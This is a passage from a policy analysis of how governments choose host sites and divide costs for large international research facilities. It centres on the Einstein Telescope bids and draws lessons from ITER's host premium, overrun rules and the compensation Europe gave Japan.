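Minimum requirements suit site defects that money cannot fix. Harrison's group planned to set limits on seismic, Newtonian and magnetic noise, and also considered rock stability and the permits a host would need. A long drive to the airport can instead count against a site's score, where other strengths may outweigh it.

Screening saves money because full site studies are expensive. It also lets governments reject a candidate by citing a published threshold, which is easier for a minister to accept than a lost vote. But the threshold is hard to set. If it is too lenient, every site passes, as happened with the European Spallation Source, where reviewers found in 2008 that Lund, Bilbao and Debrecen were all suitable. If only one site passes, the losers will suspect that someone chose the threshold to favour it. Publishing the thresholds before measurements start is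 the best protection against this suspicion.

Measurements can also come too late. Candidates were due to finish their bid books by the end of 2026, but the Meuse–Rhine team began a feasibility study for an L-shaped detector only in late November, according to BRF's *Einstein-Teleskop*. The team plans boreholes 400 to 450 metres deep, each taking about two and a half months, with more drilling from January and seismic surveys in February. Governments must then either judge one site on weaker evidence or move the deadline, which penalises the teams that were ready.

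### Independent review

For the European Spallation Source, ESFRI let the three bidding countries approve the reviewers' mandate, the questionnaire and the choice of experts in advance. The experts visited the sites, described the differences and ruled out none of the candidates. Because the bidders had approved the process, none could easily dismiss the report. The review named no winner, but it was useful because most other governments had been unwilling to choose with the information they already had.

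It is harder to say whether reviewers should rank the sites. A ranking helps a minister explain a vote for a foreign site to people at home, but it also gives the second-placed candidate a reason to attack the method. ESFRI considered an unranked assessment useful, although the unranked reports for ITER and the Spallation Source did not lead to quick decisions.

The Einstein Telescope's governments chose a much larger review to compare two possible shapes for the telescope. In *Updates from ETO*, Ferroni and Freise (2026) explain that the board gave the task to the Einstein Telescope Organisation, which coordinates the preparations. About 200 experts from more than 20 institutions wrote the resulting Geometry Comparison Report, which reached the board on 7 October 2026, according to QdS's *Einstein Telescope, Infn* (2026). The experts assessed the shapes without considering particular sites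 and found two Ls better overall.

The reviewers were not outsiders, though. Four of the five institutions that fund the coordinating organisation come from Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, and they include Nikhef and INFN, the Italian nuclear physics institute behind the Sardinian bid. Having so many participants makes it harder to call the report uninformed, but it also invites accusations of bias. The result is somewhat reassuring because it went against the triangle that the Meuse–Rhine bidders had favoured, although it also suited INFN. A small panel of foreign experts could still check the main calculations at little cost.

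### Binding offers

Governments need to know what a host will pay before they choose it, because a host's commitment to its offer weakens once it has won. An offer should state its price year and conditions, and it is binding only if a parliament or finance ministry has approved the money. Canada's ITER bid failed largely because it lacked approved funding.

Funding pledges for the Einstein Telescope are uneven. Flanders has promised €500 million, and its minister-president, Matthias Diependaele, told Belga that the money was meant to make the bid more credible. The Dutch government reserved €870 million in 2022, and Italy has announced about €950 million. Saxony had not confirmed a sum by June 2026. The Netherlands has also set aside €25 million to expand a test facility in Maastricht, and the province of Limburg is adding €4 million. The expansion will be useful whatever the board decides,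 because the facility tests techniques for both detector shapes.

Nobody yet knows what share of the cost these sums would cover. The Dutch government puts construction at €2.3 billion. Variola, who runs the coordinating organisation's project office, says in *Geometry Comparison Report and the cost estimate* that an earlier estimate of about €2 billion was "surely underestimated". Harrison's group therefore has to find a costing method that every likely member will accept and set out how bidders should present their financial terms. Without a common method, a region that underestimates the cost of its tunnels will appear to offer more.

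Partners can invite sealed offers or let bidders improve their offers in the open. Open bidding may bring in more money, but Europe and Japan kept matching each other's offers to host ITER without settling the matter. Sealed bidding ends on a fixed date, but the highest bidder may be the one that most overestimated the benefits, and may later try to renegotiate. Some bidding formulas also use the offers to compensate the losing bidders.

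### Reaching a decision

ESFRI advised that only governments that will pay for the facility should take part in the final negotiation. Bidders will pay too, but they cannot judge their own sites impartially. In the Spallation Source contest, the bidders first met under a Swiss chair and could not agree. The other interested countries then met without them under a German chair, which revealed some preferences but also brought no decision.

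The schedule of presidencies of the Council of the European Union finally helped move the talks forward. Some of the countries next in line were bidders and could not lead the talks, so the Czech presidency called the contributing countries to Prague before its term ended. ESFRI found that support from the Nordic countries and Germany's clear position had been decisive for Lund. It also thought that involving senior politicians early had made the choice of site a matter of prestige.

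The most visible sign of trouble at this stage is a decision date that keeps slipping. L'Unione Sarda's *Einstein Telescope* put the decision in early 2027 when ministers signed the first Saxony–Sardinia agreement in January 2026. Nikhef's slides from the same month gave the second quarter of that year. By June, Belga was reporting the second half, and in July TU Dresden's *Einstein Telescope* (2026) gave late 2027, the latest date so far. A few months matter little for a telescope that should run for fifty years, and the candidates used the time to negotiate with one another. A rule for what happens if the board misses the next date would still be useful, and there is precedent even for drawing lots, which the European Union has done to choose an agency's seat.

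### How the telescope's shape decides the number of hosts

The Einstein Telescope could be built as a triangle with 10-kilometre sides on one site, or as two Ls with 15-kilometre arms, which according to QdS would need separate sites at least 1,200 kilometres apart. The 2021 roadmap proposal classed it as a single-site facility, but in March 2023 IO+'s *Triangle or Double L?* reported the idea of dividing it between the Netherlands and Sardinia.

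The distance requirement favours Sardinia, which is roughly 1,200 kilometres from both Lusatia and the Meuse–Rhine region. Those two are only about 600 kilometres apart, so any suitable pair includes Sardinia. If the board chooses two L-shaped detectors, the two northern regions would mainly be competing with each other for the second one, whereas all three regions would compete for the triangle.

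Saxony made the first move in January 2026, when it signed a memorandum with Sardinia in Rome that L'Unione Sarda described as a way to defeat the Netherlands. On 17 July, German and Italian research institutions agreed in Nuoro to submit a joint application, with one L-shaped detector in each region. Saxony had also signed a declaration on 17 June with its rival, Flanders, promising joint support for the best possible telescope and closer cooperation in research, training and technology, whichever site wins. The declaration does not commit either government to the other's bid, but it gives the loser some part in the project, and both governments agreed to it while each still thought it could win.

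The Meuse–Rhine partners then changed direction. On 22 September, a Dutch government letter, *Stand van zaken Einstein Telescope* (1848.nl, 2026), called winning the telescope a cabinet priority. Six days later, two members of parliament questioned ministers about a study of cooperation with Italy (Bühler and Armut, 2026, *Het bericht ‘Italië, Nederland of allebei?’*). Sardegna Live's *Einstein Telescope, prende quota l'ipotesi della doppia L con la Sardegna* reported on 28 November that, after the report in favour of two Ls, the Netherlands, Flanders and North Rhine-Westphalia had written to their Italian counterparts to propose one L in their region and one in Sardinia.

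Italy has a strong position in any negotiation over money because it now has two possible partners and needs only one, although leaving Saxony would mean abandoning an agreement that Italian institutes signed in July. Dividing the telescope into two detectors would still leave one of the three candidate regions with nothing on its territory.

### Waiting, eliminating and dividing

The partners in three earlier projects dealt with a tie or many bidders in different ways. For the Joint European Torus (JET), the fusion experiment that preceded ITER in Europe, they mostly waited. An international team working at Culham in England had the design ready in 1975. Laboratories in Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Belgium all wanted the machine, and the European Commission preferred its own research centre at Ispra in Italy. Ministers argued for about two years. By the autumn of 1977 the choice was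 between Culham and Garching, near Munich, and the design team was close to breaking up. The ministers chose Culham on 25 October.

Britain and Germany had a reason to settle even without any goodwill between them, because they were likely to lose the design team. A popular explanation, which fits the timing, is that Germany was grateful to Britain for helping German commandos free the passengers of a hijacked Lufthansa aircraft in Mogadishu a week earlier. JET produced its first plasma in June 1983, six months after its American rival at Princeton, so Europe may have lost the lead because of the two-year delay.

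In September 1987 the US Department of Energy received 43 proposals from 25 states to host the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator with a planned ring of 87 kilometres. The department had published its technical criteria in order of importance, with geology and tunnelling first, and it required bidders to provide the land free of charge. Thirty-six passed the initial screening. A committee of the national academies of science and engineering reduced these to an unranked list of eight. New York then withdrew, and in November 1988 the department chose a site near Waxahachie in Texas. Congress had barred the department from considering financial incentives, so that rich states could not buy the project, but Texas voters had already approved up to $1 billion in bonds.

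The department could choose among so many candidates in only fourteen months because it was paying for most of the machine and no state could veto its choice. It had nothing comparable to offer the losing states, and many of their representatives lost interest once the money was going to Texas. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after about $2 billion of spending. The cost estimate had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, which, along with pressure to cut the deficit, would have endangered the project anyway. But the competition, though efficient, had left the collider with few supporters when it needed them. An international project is more exposed to this risk because its losing bidders are also expected to help pay for it.

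The partners in the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope made up of many antennas, divided the facility between two bidders. In 2006 they narrowed four candidates to two: South Africa, with eight African partners, and Australia, with New Zealand. In early 2012 an expert committee found both sites suitable but preferred South Africa. The member governments instead asked a working group to study a division, and on 25 May 2012 the members that had not bid agreed to one. South Africa would get most of the dishes, which observe at middle frequencies, and Australia would get the low-frequency antennas and a smaller set of dishes.

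Harrison's group cites this contest as a model of quantitative weighting. The weighting produced an answer, but the governments did not fully follow it, because they wanted to keep both hosts' money and the telescopes each had already started to build. Australia's share shrank in 2015, when the partners postponed its additional dishes to stay within a €650 million construction budget. A division that satisfies both bidders when it is made therefore needs some protection against later cuts.

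### What it costs to divide a facility

Splitting the Square Kilometre Array across two continents sacrificed little performance because its dishes and its low-frequency antennas work as separate instruments. However, the partners must provide power, data links, maintenance staff and computing on both continents. A fusion reactor cannot be split this way, so Europe and Japan could share out only the supporting facilities.

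Dividing the Einstein Telescope between sites would change the instrument's design. *Science with the Einstein Telescope* describes the triangular design as three detectors that share the same three sides. Each detector consists of two interferometers, one for low frequencies and one for high. The comparison below assumes that each L-shaped detector in the divided design would also contain such a pair.

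| | One triangle | Two Ls |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 1 | 2 |
| Total length of the arms | 3 × 10 = 30 km | 4 × 15 = 60 km |
| Interferometers | 6 | 4 |
| Cost of the instruments | higher | lower |
| Scientific strength | measures its own noise | better on most key goals, including locating sources |
| Greater exposure to | technical and performance risks | governance and organisational risks |

Splitting the telescope therefore seems to improve most of the science. Two distant detectors receive a wave at slightly different times, which helps astronomers locate its source, and a local disturbance will usually affect only one. The triangle has one advantage that two Ls cannot match in the same way. Adding the signals of its three detectors cancels any gravitational wave and leaves only noise, which physicists could remove from the data. Starckx reports doubts about how well this would work,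 since nobody has built such a detector and different kinds of noise might be connected.

The money is less clear. Let *t* be the cost of a kilometre of tunnel, *s* the cost of the shafts, caverns and buildings that each site needs, and *i* the cost of an interferometer. A triangle then costs 30*t* + *s* + 6*i* and two Ls cost 60*t* + 2*s* + 4*i*, so dividing the telescope adds

30*t* + *s* − 2*i*.

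Every €10 million in the tunnel price per kilometre adds €300 million to this difference. The triangle would need wider tunnels, which narrows the gap somewhat. *The ET Baseline Detector Layout (2025)* nevertheless predicts that underground construction will dominate the cost, and according to Variola's presentation, the Geometry Comparison Report leaves out civil works. The report's finding that the triangle's instruments cost more therefore covers only the 2*i* in the formula. The candidates' engineering firms are estimating the rest for the bids.

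Two sites can also attract more money than one, because a second host may pay for tunnels on its own territory that it would never have financed abroad. The planners of the Extreme Light Infrastructure, a European laser project, considered three sites for similar reasons. European regional funds could pay for construction there, but ESFRI warned that the host countries might struggle with the running costs once those funds ended. The other partners can afford a second site only if its host also pays the extra costs.

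## Setting the host's share of the cost

A government that wins a site contest has promised to pay more than its partners, and it gains only if hosting is worth the extra. Let *C* be the cost of building the facility, *h* the share of it that a government pays as host, *n* the share it would pay towards the same facility elsewhere, and *E* the additional benefit of having the facility at home. Hosting is worthwhile when

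*E* > (*h* − *n*)*C*.

The host premium is *h* − *n*. Partners can fix it in a treaty, but not the total cost, *C*. ITER's cost has grown so much that Europe's premium in euros is several times what its ministers expected, although the percentages have not changed since 2006.

### ITER's formula

Under the 2005 deal on ITER, the host would pay 50 percent of the construction cost and each of the five other members 10 percent. Europe would have paid 10 percent if Japan had been chosen as host, so hosting added 40 percentage points to its share. The parties expected construction to cost €4.57 billion in 2000 prices, which put Europe's premium for hosting at about €1.8 billion.

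India joined that December. With a seventh member and unchanged promises, the contributions came to 110 percent of the cost (50 + 6 × 10). According to the European Commission's 2006 proposal, the members divided each share by 1.1 for the initial budget, so that Europe pays 5/11 and every other member 1/11, and kept the surplus tenth as a reserve. The ITER Council, where all seven have a seat, can release the reserve only by unanimous decision, and the members would then fund it in the same proportions. If they used all of it, Europe's contribution as a fraction of the original estimate would be

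5/11 + (5/11 × 1/10) = 1/2,

and each of the others would pay 1/10. India's arrival therefore lowered nobody's maximum commitment under the formula. It provided a 10 percent contingency instead.

| Percent of the cost | Construction, six members | Construction, seven members | Seven members, with the full reserve | Operation and dismantling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 50 | 45.5 | 50 | 34 |
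| Japan | 10 | 9.1 | 10 | 13 |
| United States | 10 | 9.1 | 10 | 13 |
| China, Russia, South Korea (each) | 10 | 9.1 | 10 | 10 |
| India | – | 9.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Europe's host premium, in points | 40 | 36.4 | 40 | about 21 |

The exact value of 5/11 is 45.45 percent, so the 45.6 percent on ITER's website is slightly too high.

The host's premium for the operating phase is an estimate. Europe will pay 34 percent as host. If the reactor were in Japan, Europe would presumably pay Japan's 13 percent, so the premium is 21 points. If Europe paid only the basic 10 percent, the premium would be 24 points. The United States also pays 13 percent and hosts no facility, so the extra 3 points have little to do with the site.

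The reason for lowering the premium when the reactor starts up is not obvious, because ITER will spend much of its running budget near Cadarache for decades, on electricity, services and salaries. But construction gives the host's industry a large block of contracts that no foreign firm could easily carry out, while the treaty gives every member the same right to the results of the experiments. Dividing running costs more equally fits that equal right and also suits a host that worries about open-ended commitments.

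Members split the cost of dismantling by the same formula as operating costs. In 2001 values, the estimates are €281 million for deactivation, of which Europe's share is €95.5 million, and €530 million for decommissioning, of which Europe's share is €180 million. Members will pay the decommissioning money into a fund while the reactor runs. After five years of deactivation, the ITER Organization will hand the fund and the radioactive buildings to France, which will then be responsible for the rest of the work. The estimates are old, and the organisation has yet to revise them for its new schedule. If the fund is too small, France will be in a weak position to ask six other governments for more, because the experiment they paid for will be over.

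### What France pays

Euratom, as host party, owes the 45.5 percent, but France pays part of it. When the members agreed on the formula, Europe's share was 50 percent, and the EU limited the charge to its own budget to 40 percent of the construction cost. France pays the remaining fifth of Europe's share. That share is now 5/11, so France covers 1/11 of construction, or 9.09 percent, the figure in Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025*. In direct payments, France therefore contributes the same share as Japan, which competed to host the reactor and lost, and India, which did not compete.

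If the reactor had gone to Rokkasho, the EU budget would probably have covered Europe's 1/11 of the cost, and France would have paid nothing directly. Because Europe is the host, the EU budget pays 4/11 and France pays 1/11. The EU budget therefore covers 27.3 of the 36.4 percentage points in the hosting premium, and France covers 9.1.

France also pays into the EU budget. If it supplies about a sixth of that money, its total share of construction costs is about 15 percent (9.1 directly and 6.1 through the EU), compared with about 1.5 percent if the reactor had been built in Japan. Other European taxpayers still bear well over half of the premium for a site whose contracts have gone mostly to firms in France.

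France's one-fifth share also applies to only part of Europe's bill. It excludes Fusion for Energy's administrative costs, the test modules for breeding tritium fuel, the transport of components, a planned materials test facility called DONES, and the Broader Approach, the side payment that helped bring the reactor to France. French laboratories have built equipment for the Broader Approach projects in Japan, but under arrangements separate from France's regular contribution as host.

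France's promise to help pay for ITER used to have an end date. In 2022, seventeen years after the Moscow decision, the French government and the European Commission exchanged letters that extended it to the whole life of the project, with effect from 2021. The timing of the payments remains flexible. In 2024 France paid €60 million instead of the planned €126.6 million. It paid €5 million of the shortfall in 2025, and the 2026 budget includes another €20.5 million, which leaves about €41 million to pay before the EU's current budget period ends in 2027. France's regular contribution for 2025 was €134 million, while Euratom paid €635 million.

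Some hosting costs fall outside the shares. Europe prepares the site and pays to move the other members' components to Cadarache from the port of Fos-sur-Mer or the airport at Marignane. Within France, the regional and local authorities around Cadarache pledged €467 million towards the project and associated works, including the widened road for the heaviest convoys. That was slightly more than €415 million, which was 9.09 percent of the original construction estimate. Such pledges move part of the cost to the places where contractors hire and scientists rent houses. A ministry comparing bids can also easily overlook them, because they appear in a dozen budgets.

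### Host shares at other facilities

ITER has the lowest host share in the comparison below, although Europe is by far its largest contributor. The ESRF figure is the joint French-German offer that ESFRI described.

| Facility | Host | Host's share of construction | Largest other share | Date of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Euratom, with France paying 9.1% | 45.5% | 9.1% (six members) | 2006 |
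| European Spallation Source | Sweden 35%, Denmark 12.5% | 47.5% | Germany, 11% | 2015 |
| European XFEL | Germany | 58% | Russia, 27% | 2017 |
| FAIR | Germany | about 70% | Russia, about 17% | 2010 |
| ESRF | France, with Germany as co-founder | 68% offered jointly | – | 1984 |

FAIR is a complex of particle accelerators under construction in Darmstadt. Its host share is high for much the same reason as HERA's was. A German laboratory planned the machine, and Germany then looked for partners. A country that starts a project at home does not have to outbid other candidates, but it has to pay for whatever its partners do not want to finance. Russia was FAIR's second-largest contributor. After the invasion of Ukraine, the partners suspended cooperation with Russia, and Germany had to provide most of the additional money for a reduced first stage.

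These shares are larger than the host premium, since a large country would pay a substantial share of a facility built anywhere. Comparing what a country pays as host with what it pays toward a facility abroad gives a rough estimate of the premium. Germany pays 58 percent of the European XFEL at home and 11 percent of the Spallation Source in Sweden, a gap of 47 points. Sweden pays 35 percent of the Spallation Source and between 1 and 3 percent of the XFEL, a gap of at least 32. The comparison is crude because German and Swedish scientists do not value the two machines equally, but the results lie on either side of ITER's 36 points. A premium of 30 to 50 points seems normal for European facilities that several governments finance.

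The ESRF is a useful exception. France, the host, now pays 27.5 percent of the budget, barely more than the 24 percent paid by Germany, its main partner. France accepted a high initial share in exchange for Grenoble being chosen without a contest, but a growing membership has since taken over much of the cost.

### How Lund won the Spallation Source

Most of the contributing countries backed Lund over Bilbao and Debrecen in May 2009. ESFRI considered Nordic support decisive, and that support included funding. Denmark became the second host state, took on 12.5 percent of the construction cost, and received the facility's data management centre, in Copenhagen, across the strait from Lund. Norway added 2.5 percent. Together with Sweden's 35 percent, these contributions meant that half the budget was already in place for the remaining countries if they chose Lund. A country bidding alone would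 have had to cover that half itself or ask the others to contribute more.

Denmark, like the EU budget at Cadarache, pays part of the premium that would otherwise fall on the country with the building site. But Denmark volunteered, because many of its scientists and some of its firms can use a machine less than an hour from its capital, and it received a facility of its own. Most EU members were not in that position when they agreed to pay for ITER. A candidate with a rich neighbour that expects to benefit can make a larger offer while paying less itself, and its bid is harder to dismiss as serving one national interest. This is part of the reasoning behind the Meuse–Rhine bid for the Einstein Telescope.

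### The collider that nobody has offered to host

The premium can also stop a project before it starts. Physicists designed the International Linear Collider as a global project, and from about 2012 most of them expected to build it in northern Japan. No other government offered to host it. A shortened version would have cost about ¥800 billion in 2018, and planners usually assumed that the host would pay about half.

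Suppose Japan would pay 10 percent of a collider elsewhere. The premium is then 40 points, and hosting makes sense only if the extra benefit exceeds

(0.5 − 0.1) × ¥800 billion = ¥320 billion.

In December 2018, Japan's science council declined to support the project because of its cost and because it was unclear how other countries would share it. The following March, the science ministry said it was not ready to declare an interest in hosting. Partner governments had still not promised substantial sums when an expert panel advised in 2022 that the question of hosting be set aside.

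Those governments also waited, because they did not want to name a figure until Japan had made an offer, while Japan wanted to know what they would pay before making one. ITER's members avoided this deadlock by agreeing on cost shares for either site in December 2003, a year and a half before they chose one, so ministers in Paris and Tokyo could calculate what winning would cost. An agreed formula would not have made the collider cheaper, and Japan might still have refused, but it would at least have shown whether the obstacle was the ¥320 billion or uncertainty about what other governments would pay. Japan also had no rival bidder, so it had no reason to hurry and its partners had no second offer to compare.

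Overruns make this calculation worse. A finance ministry that expects to pay half of ¥800 billion also has to consider paying half of ¥1,200 billion if the tunnel costs more than planned, and the benefit of hosting would not grow in proportion.

### Who pays when the cost rises

ITER's percentages describe the value of what each member delivers, not what it spends. In 2006 the members divided the reactor into about 90 packages and gave each a fixed value in ITER's own accounting units. When a member reaches a milestone, the ITER Organization checks the work and then credits the member with the agreed part of the package's value. According to Fusion for Energy's accounts, a member must earn the full value of each package regardless of what the work cost.

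If a package has a value of 100 and the manufacturer charges 160, the member receives a credit of 100 and pays the other 60 alone. If the manufacturer charges 80, the member keeps the saving. An overrun of €100 million on a European building therefore costs Europe €100 million, while the same overrun on a Japanese magnet costs Europe nothing. The main exception is the work that Europe passed to Japan as part of the site bargain, which Europe pays for in cash. If the central organisation in Cadarache overspends by €100 million, Europe pays €45.5 million and each of the other members pays €9.1 million, because the members fund that budget in cash.

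This rule gives each government a strong reason to control its own contractors, and none has to show its accounts to the others or pay for an inefficient factory abroad. Members also like in-kind work because they can spend the money at home. The new plan for the reactor requires 48 more gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves. Fusion for Energy has offered to supply up to 16 of them in return for a smaller cash contribution. It made the offer because it wants European firms to learn how to make gyrotrons, even though it would have to pay for any overrun itself.

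The shares members actually pay can therefore differ widely from those in the treaty. If the original total is set at 100, and Europe's packages double in cost while everyone else's rise by half, Europe would pay 90.9 out of 172.7, or 53 percent of all spending. Its official share would still be 45.5 percent.

Europe is more likely than the other members to lose from such a drift because it has the largest share, and so the most packages that can go wrong, including the buildings. A magnet factory works to a drawing and ships the result, but a reactor building has to fit everything that the seven members put inside it. When a component becomes heavier or needs another pipe, the builders may have to alter existing walls and openings. Fusion for Energy says such changes in requirements have been a major problem in past years and does not expect them to stop.

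The host's costs also depend on France's nuclear safety authority, which has the final say on the buildings but deals only with the ITER Organization on the project. Fusion for Energy pays for most of the construction that results from the authority's decisions, and it warns in its accounts that further demands could be very expensive.

Delay raises costs even when nothing else changes, because contractors keep staff and equipment on site and then claim for the extra time. One of Fusion for Energy's building contractors made such a claim in June 2025. The two sides settled part of it for up to €1.5 million and asked a panel of adjudicators to help with the rest.

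The members have softened the rule since 2006. A reserve fund managed by the ITER Organization now pays for changes that the organisation has requested since March 2015. Fusion for Energy recorded €5.8 million of income from the fund in 2025, less than 1 percent of its €650 million in operational expenses. Cash has also become a larger part of Europe's contribution than the treaty's emphasis on components suggests. Fusion for Energy committed €979 million in 2025, of which €430 million was its cash contribution to the ITER Organization for the following year. All seven members share any overruns in the cash-funded part of the project.

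### Europe's successive estimates

Europe's latest estimate is €19.0 billion in 2008 values, or €27.6 billion in 2025 values. The difference is entirely due to inflation, so a newspaper that compares an old figure with a new one without adjusting for inflation can exaggerate the growth in cost by almost half.

| Europe's estimate | What it covers | In 2008 values | In later values |
|---|---|---|---|
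| Original | construction | €2.7 billion | – |
| Ceiling of July 2010 | construction, up to 2020 | €6.6 billion | – |
| End of 2023 | all obligations | – | €21.6 billion (2024 values) |
| End of 2024 | all obligations | about €18.1 billion | €25.8 billion (2024 values) |
| End of 2025 | all obligations | €19.0 billion | €27.6 billion (2025 values) |
| End of 2025 | ITER construction only | €16.0 billion | €23.3 billion (2025 values) |

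In constant prices, Europe now expects to pay about six times the original €2.7 billion for construction alone. The comparison is imperfect because the latest estimate includes Fusion for Energy's running costs until 2034, while the 2010 ceiling covered only the years to 2020. But no plausible correction would bring the latest estimate close to the original.

During 2024, the estimate rose from €21.6 billion to €25.8 billion (in 2024 values). In its latest report on the EU's joint undertakings, which include Fusion for Energy, the European Court of Auditors attributed most of the increase to the new plan that the ITER Organization proposed in June 2024. That plan delays the end of assembly by ten years, to 2035, and the project's closure from 2042 to 2059. It also replaces beryllium with tungsten on the reactor's inner wall. The ITER Council adopted the plan for day-to-day work without formally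 approving it or its cost.

Euratom and France will have to cover the additional €4.2 billion. If the French formula applied to all of it, France would owe about €840 million. The auditors doubted that either could finance the increase sustainably. They also warned that other countries' fusion projects could make ITER less relevant during the delay. According to Science|Business, a research policy news service, Fusion for Energy acknowledged these risks but said that the new plan's use of tungsten and simpler facilities for handling radioactive parts should make the safety case easier and reduce some costs.

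Inflation after the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine caused little of the growth. Fusion for Energy puts its effect at €224 million in 2008 values, a little over 1 percent of the total. In 2025 the cost estimate rose by another €0.9 billion in 2008 values. About €0.4 billion of this came from the new plan. Most of the rest came from revised costs for DONES and for one of the host's contributions, a building where robots will maintain radioactive components.

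The total is probably still too low. It adds up the likely cost of each activity and the expected cost of its risks, so it has no large margin for several activities going wrong at once. Apart from €648 million for spare parts and dismantling, it also leaves out costs after 2042, when Fusion for Energy's legal mandate ends, although the project now runs to 2059. Europe expects to spend €2.5 billion on operation from 2035 to 2042, or about €315 million a year. At that rate, the remaining seventeen years would add more than €5 billion in 2025 values.

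When Fusion for Energy calculated its dismantling costs at the end of 2024, it treated 69 percent of its construction obligation as complete. A year later it used 51 percent, even though it had kept paying contractors, because the new plan had made the obligation much larger.

France has a separate worry about the schedule. Its 2012 decree for the reactor requires operation to begin before April 2037, about two years after the new target, unless the French government grants an extension. The government could hardly refuse one after France has paid a fifth of Europe's share for decades, but granting it would reopen an argument about nuclear safety that France alone, as host, would have to handle.

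All this has made the premium much larger. When the ministers agreed on the extra 4/11 for the host, it was worth about €1.7 billion in 2000 prices. If Europe had been an ordinary member, with 1/11 of construction instead of 5/11, it might have paid a fifth of the €23.3 billion, which puts the premium at €18 billion to €19 billion in 2025 values. This is only a rough estimate, because an ordinary member would have had no buildings to pay for and a different set of components.

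Europe's budgets have not matched its cost estimates. The EU cut Fusion for Energy's 2021–2027 allocation by €1.05 billion, or 19 percent, in its annual budgets for 2023 to 2025. The agency had been slow to use its money, committing only 70 percent of what was available in 2023, so not all of the cut caused delays. It must still pay about €15.5 billion in 2025 values. Excluding the part due after 2042, that is around €870 million a year for seventeen years, compared with payments of €789 million in 2025.

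On 2 December 2026 the European Commission published a strategy to shift the EU's fusion effort towards commercial use (*First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition*, 2026). *欧盟发布首份核聚变能源战略* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) reports that the strategy proposes money for ITER's construction and operation in the 2028–2034 budget. The strategy also includes plans for two new test facilities and public support for private power plants, so ITER will face more competition for European fusion money just as its host needs to pay more.

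### Should the partners cap the host's liability?

One argument for making the host pay for overruns is that it has control over construction. It knows the site, chooses the builders and negotiates with its own authorities. The host also recovers some of the money, since a more expensive building at Cadarache means more work for firms in France, which India has little reason to fund. Full liability also encourages honest bids. A region that wants the Einstein Telescope can win by quoting too low a price for its tunnels, and a cap on its liability would let it pass the difference to its partners afterwards.

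In practice, the host lacks much of this control. Europe did not decide to replace beryllium, and it could not stop other members from altering components that its buildings had to hold. Unlimited liability may also scare off the only candidate, as the collider case suggests. It also protects partners less than it appears to on paper, because a host that finds the bill too high can pay late or cut its agency's budget. ITER's other members cannot finish the host's building themselves, or run their components until it is finished. France paid late in 2024 and the EU cut its agency's budget for three years, though neither broke its promise to deliver.

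Whether sharing overruns weakens the host's discipline depends on its share. Suppose that a survey of the ground costs €10 million and should prevent €30 million of extra building costs, and that the host pays a fraction *a* of any overrun. It will order the survey if

30*a* > 10, that is, if *a* > 1/3.

With full liability, *a* is 1 and the host orders the survey. If the members pool overruns by ITER's formula, *a* is 5/11 for the host, which still orders the survey because doing so saves it €13.6 million. An ordinary member responsible for similar work would save only €2.7 million, so it would not order one. If the host's liability is capped, it has no financial reason to order the survey once it reaches the cap, because *a* is then zero.

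Pooling is therefore much less risky for the host's packages than for anyone else's, and a hard cap is the worst of the three arrangements for controlling costs. A cap on a percentage also doesn't limit the amount of money paid. The EU's rule that its budget would carry no more than 40 percent of construction protected it against France paying too little, but not against construction becoming six times as expensive. The 2010 ceiling did limit the money, but Europe still had to deliver the same buildings and components, so the unpaid part of the cost moved into later budgets.

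Partners could instead divide the cost of overruns by cause. The host would pay when its contractors fail or the ground at its site is worse than it claimed, and a common fund would pay for changes that other members or the central organisation request. ITER's reserve fund works roughly this way, but the members created it late. Their original reserve of one tenth was also far too small, and any member could block its use. Arguments about causes would be frequent in a project where one late change leads to several others, so the partners would need an engineer they all trust to settle these disputes quickly.

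A threshold is simpler to administer. Suppose a host offers buildings for €1 billion and agrees to cover any overrun up to 30 percent, after which all the members share the rest by ITER's formula. If the buildings end up costing €2 billion, the host pays €1.3 billion plus 5/11 of the remaining €700 million, for a total of about €1.62 billion. Each of the six other members pays about €64 million. The host still loses heavily if it underestimates the cost, and each of the other members has a reason to hesitate before requesting another change to the buildings.

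## Compensating the losing candidate

When a host pays half the cost of a facility, all its partners pay less, including those that never sought to host it. The government that lost the contest gains no more from this than the others do. In 2005 Europe therefore promised Japan additional benefits. Japan and the European Union (2005) set them out in *The roles of the Host and the non-Host for the ITER Project*, which is the full title of the Joint Paper. It is dated 5 May, seven weeks before the ministers in Moscow decided who would take which role.

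### What the host promised

The largest concession to Japan within ITER was an extra share of the component supply. Members normally supply components in proportion to what they pay, which would have meant 50 percent for Europe and 10 percent for Japan. Under the Joint Paper, Europe buys components worth another 10 percent of the total from Japanese industry and pays for them out of its own half, so Japan supplies 20 percent of the components while paying 10 percent of the cost.

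The two sides were to choose these components together, starting from Japan's wishes, as long as the choice helped the project run smoothly. They fixed the amount at 302,100 of ITER's own accounting units so that exchange rates would not affect it. They left the method of transfer to be decided later, requiring only that it be efficient and comply with each side's rules on public money. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan, EU reach basic agreement over ITER* (2005) valued the work at about ¥57 billion, a tenth of the expected construction cost of ¥570 billion.

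Europe made a similar concession on staff. As host, it was supposed to provide half of the ITER Organization's employees, but it gave a fifth of those posts to Japan, so that Europe would fill 40 percent of all posts and Japan 20 percent.

It also promised to support a "suitably qualified" Japanese candidate for Director-General. It could not promise the post because the other members had a say in the appointment. A Director-General also has to serve every member, so the post would give Japan more prestige and knowledge of the project than control over it.

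Some headquarters functions would also take place in Japan. The Joint Paper's only example is a significant number of the ITER Council's meetings, which is probably the easiest concession on the list to grant.

The promise on voting mattered to other members besides Japan. If votes had been proportional to contributions, Europe would have held 50 out of 100 and each of the other five members 10. Europe could then have formed a majority with any one partner, while the other members could not have formed one without Europe. Europe instead agreed to a weighted system that would prevent it from dominating the Council. China and Russia benefited from this as much as Japan, although neither had given up a site.

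The Broader Approach was to give Japan fusion facilities of its own. Europe and Japan would each contribute ¥49 billion, or €339 million, to joint projects on Japanese territory while ITER was under construction. Japan would choose from a list that the six parties had drawn up in January 2004:

- the engineering design, and possibly the construction, of a facility that tests materials under the neutron bombardment they would suffer in a fusion power plant
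- a research centre for computer simulation and for taking part in ITER's experiments from a distance
- a centre for coordinating power-plant technology
- a new tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion machine like ITER but smaller, to support its experiments

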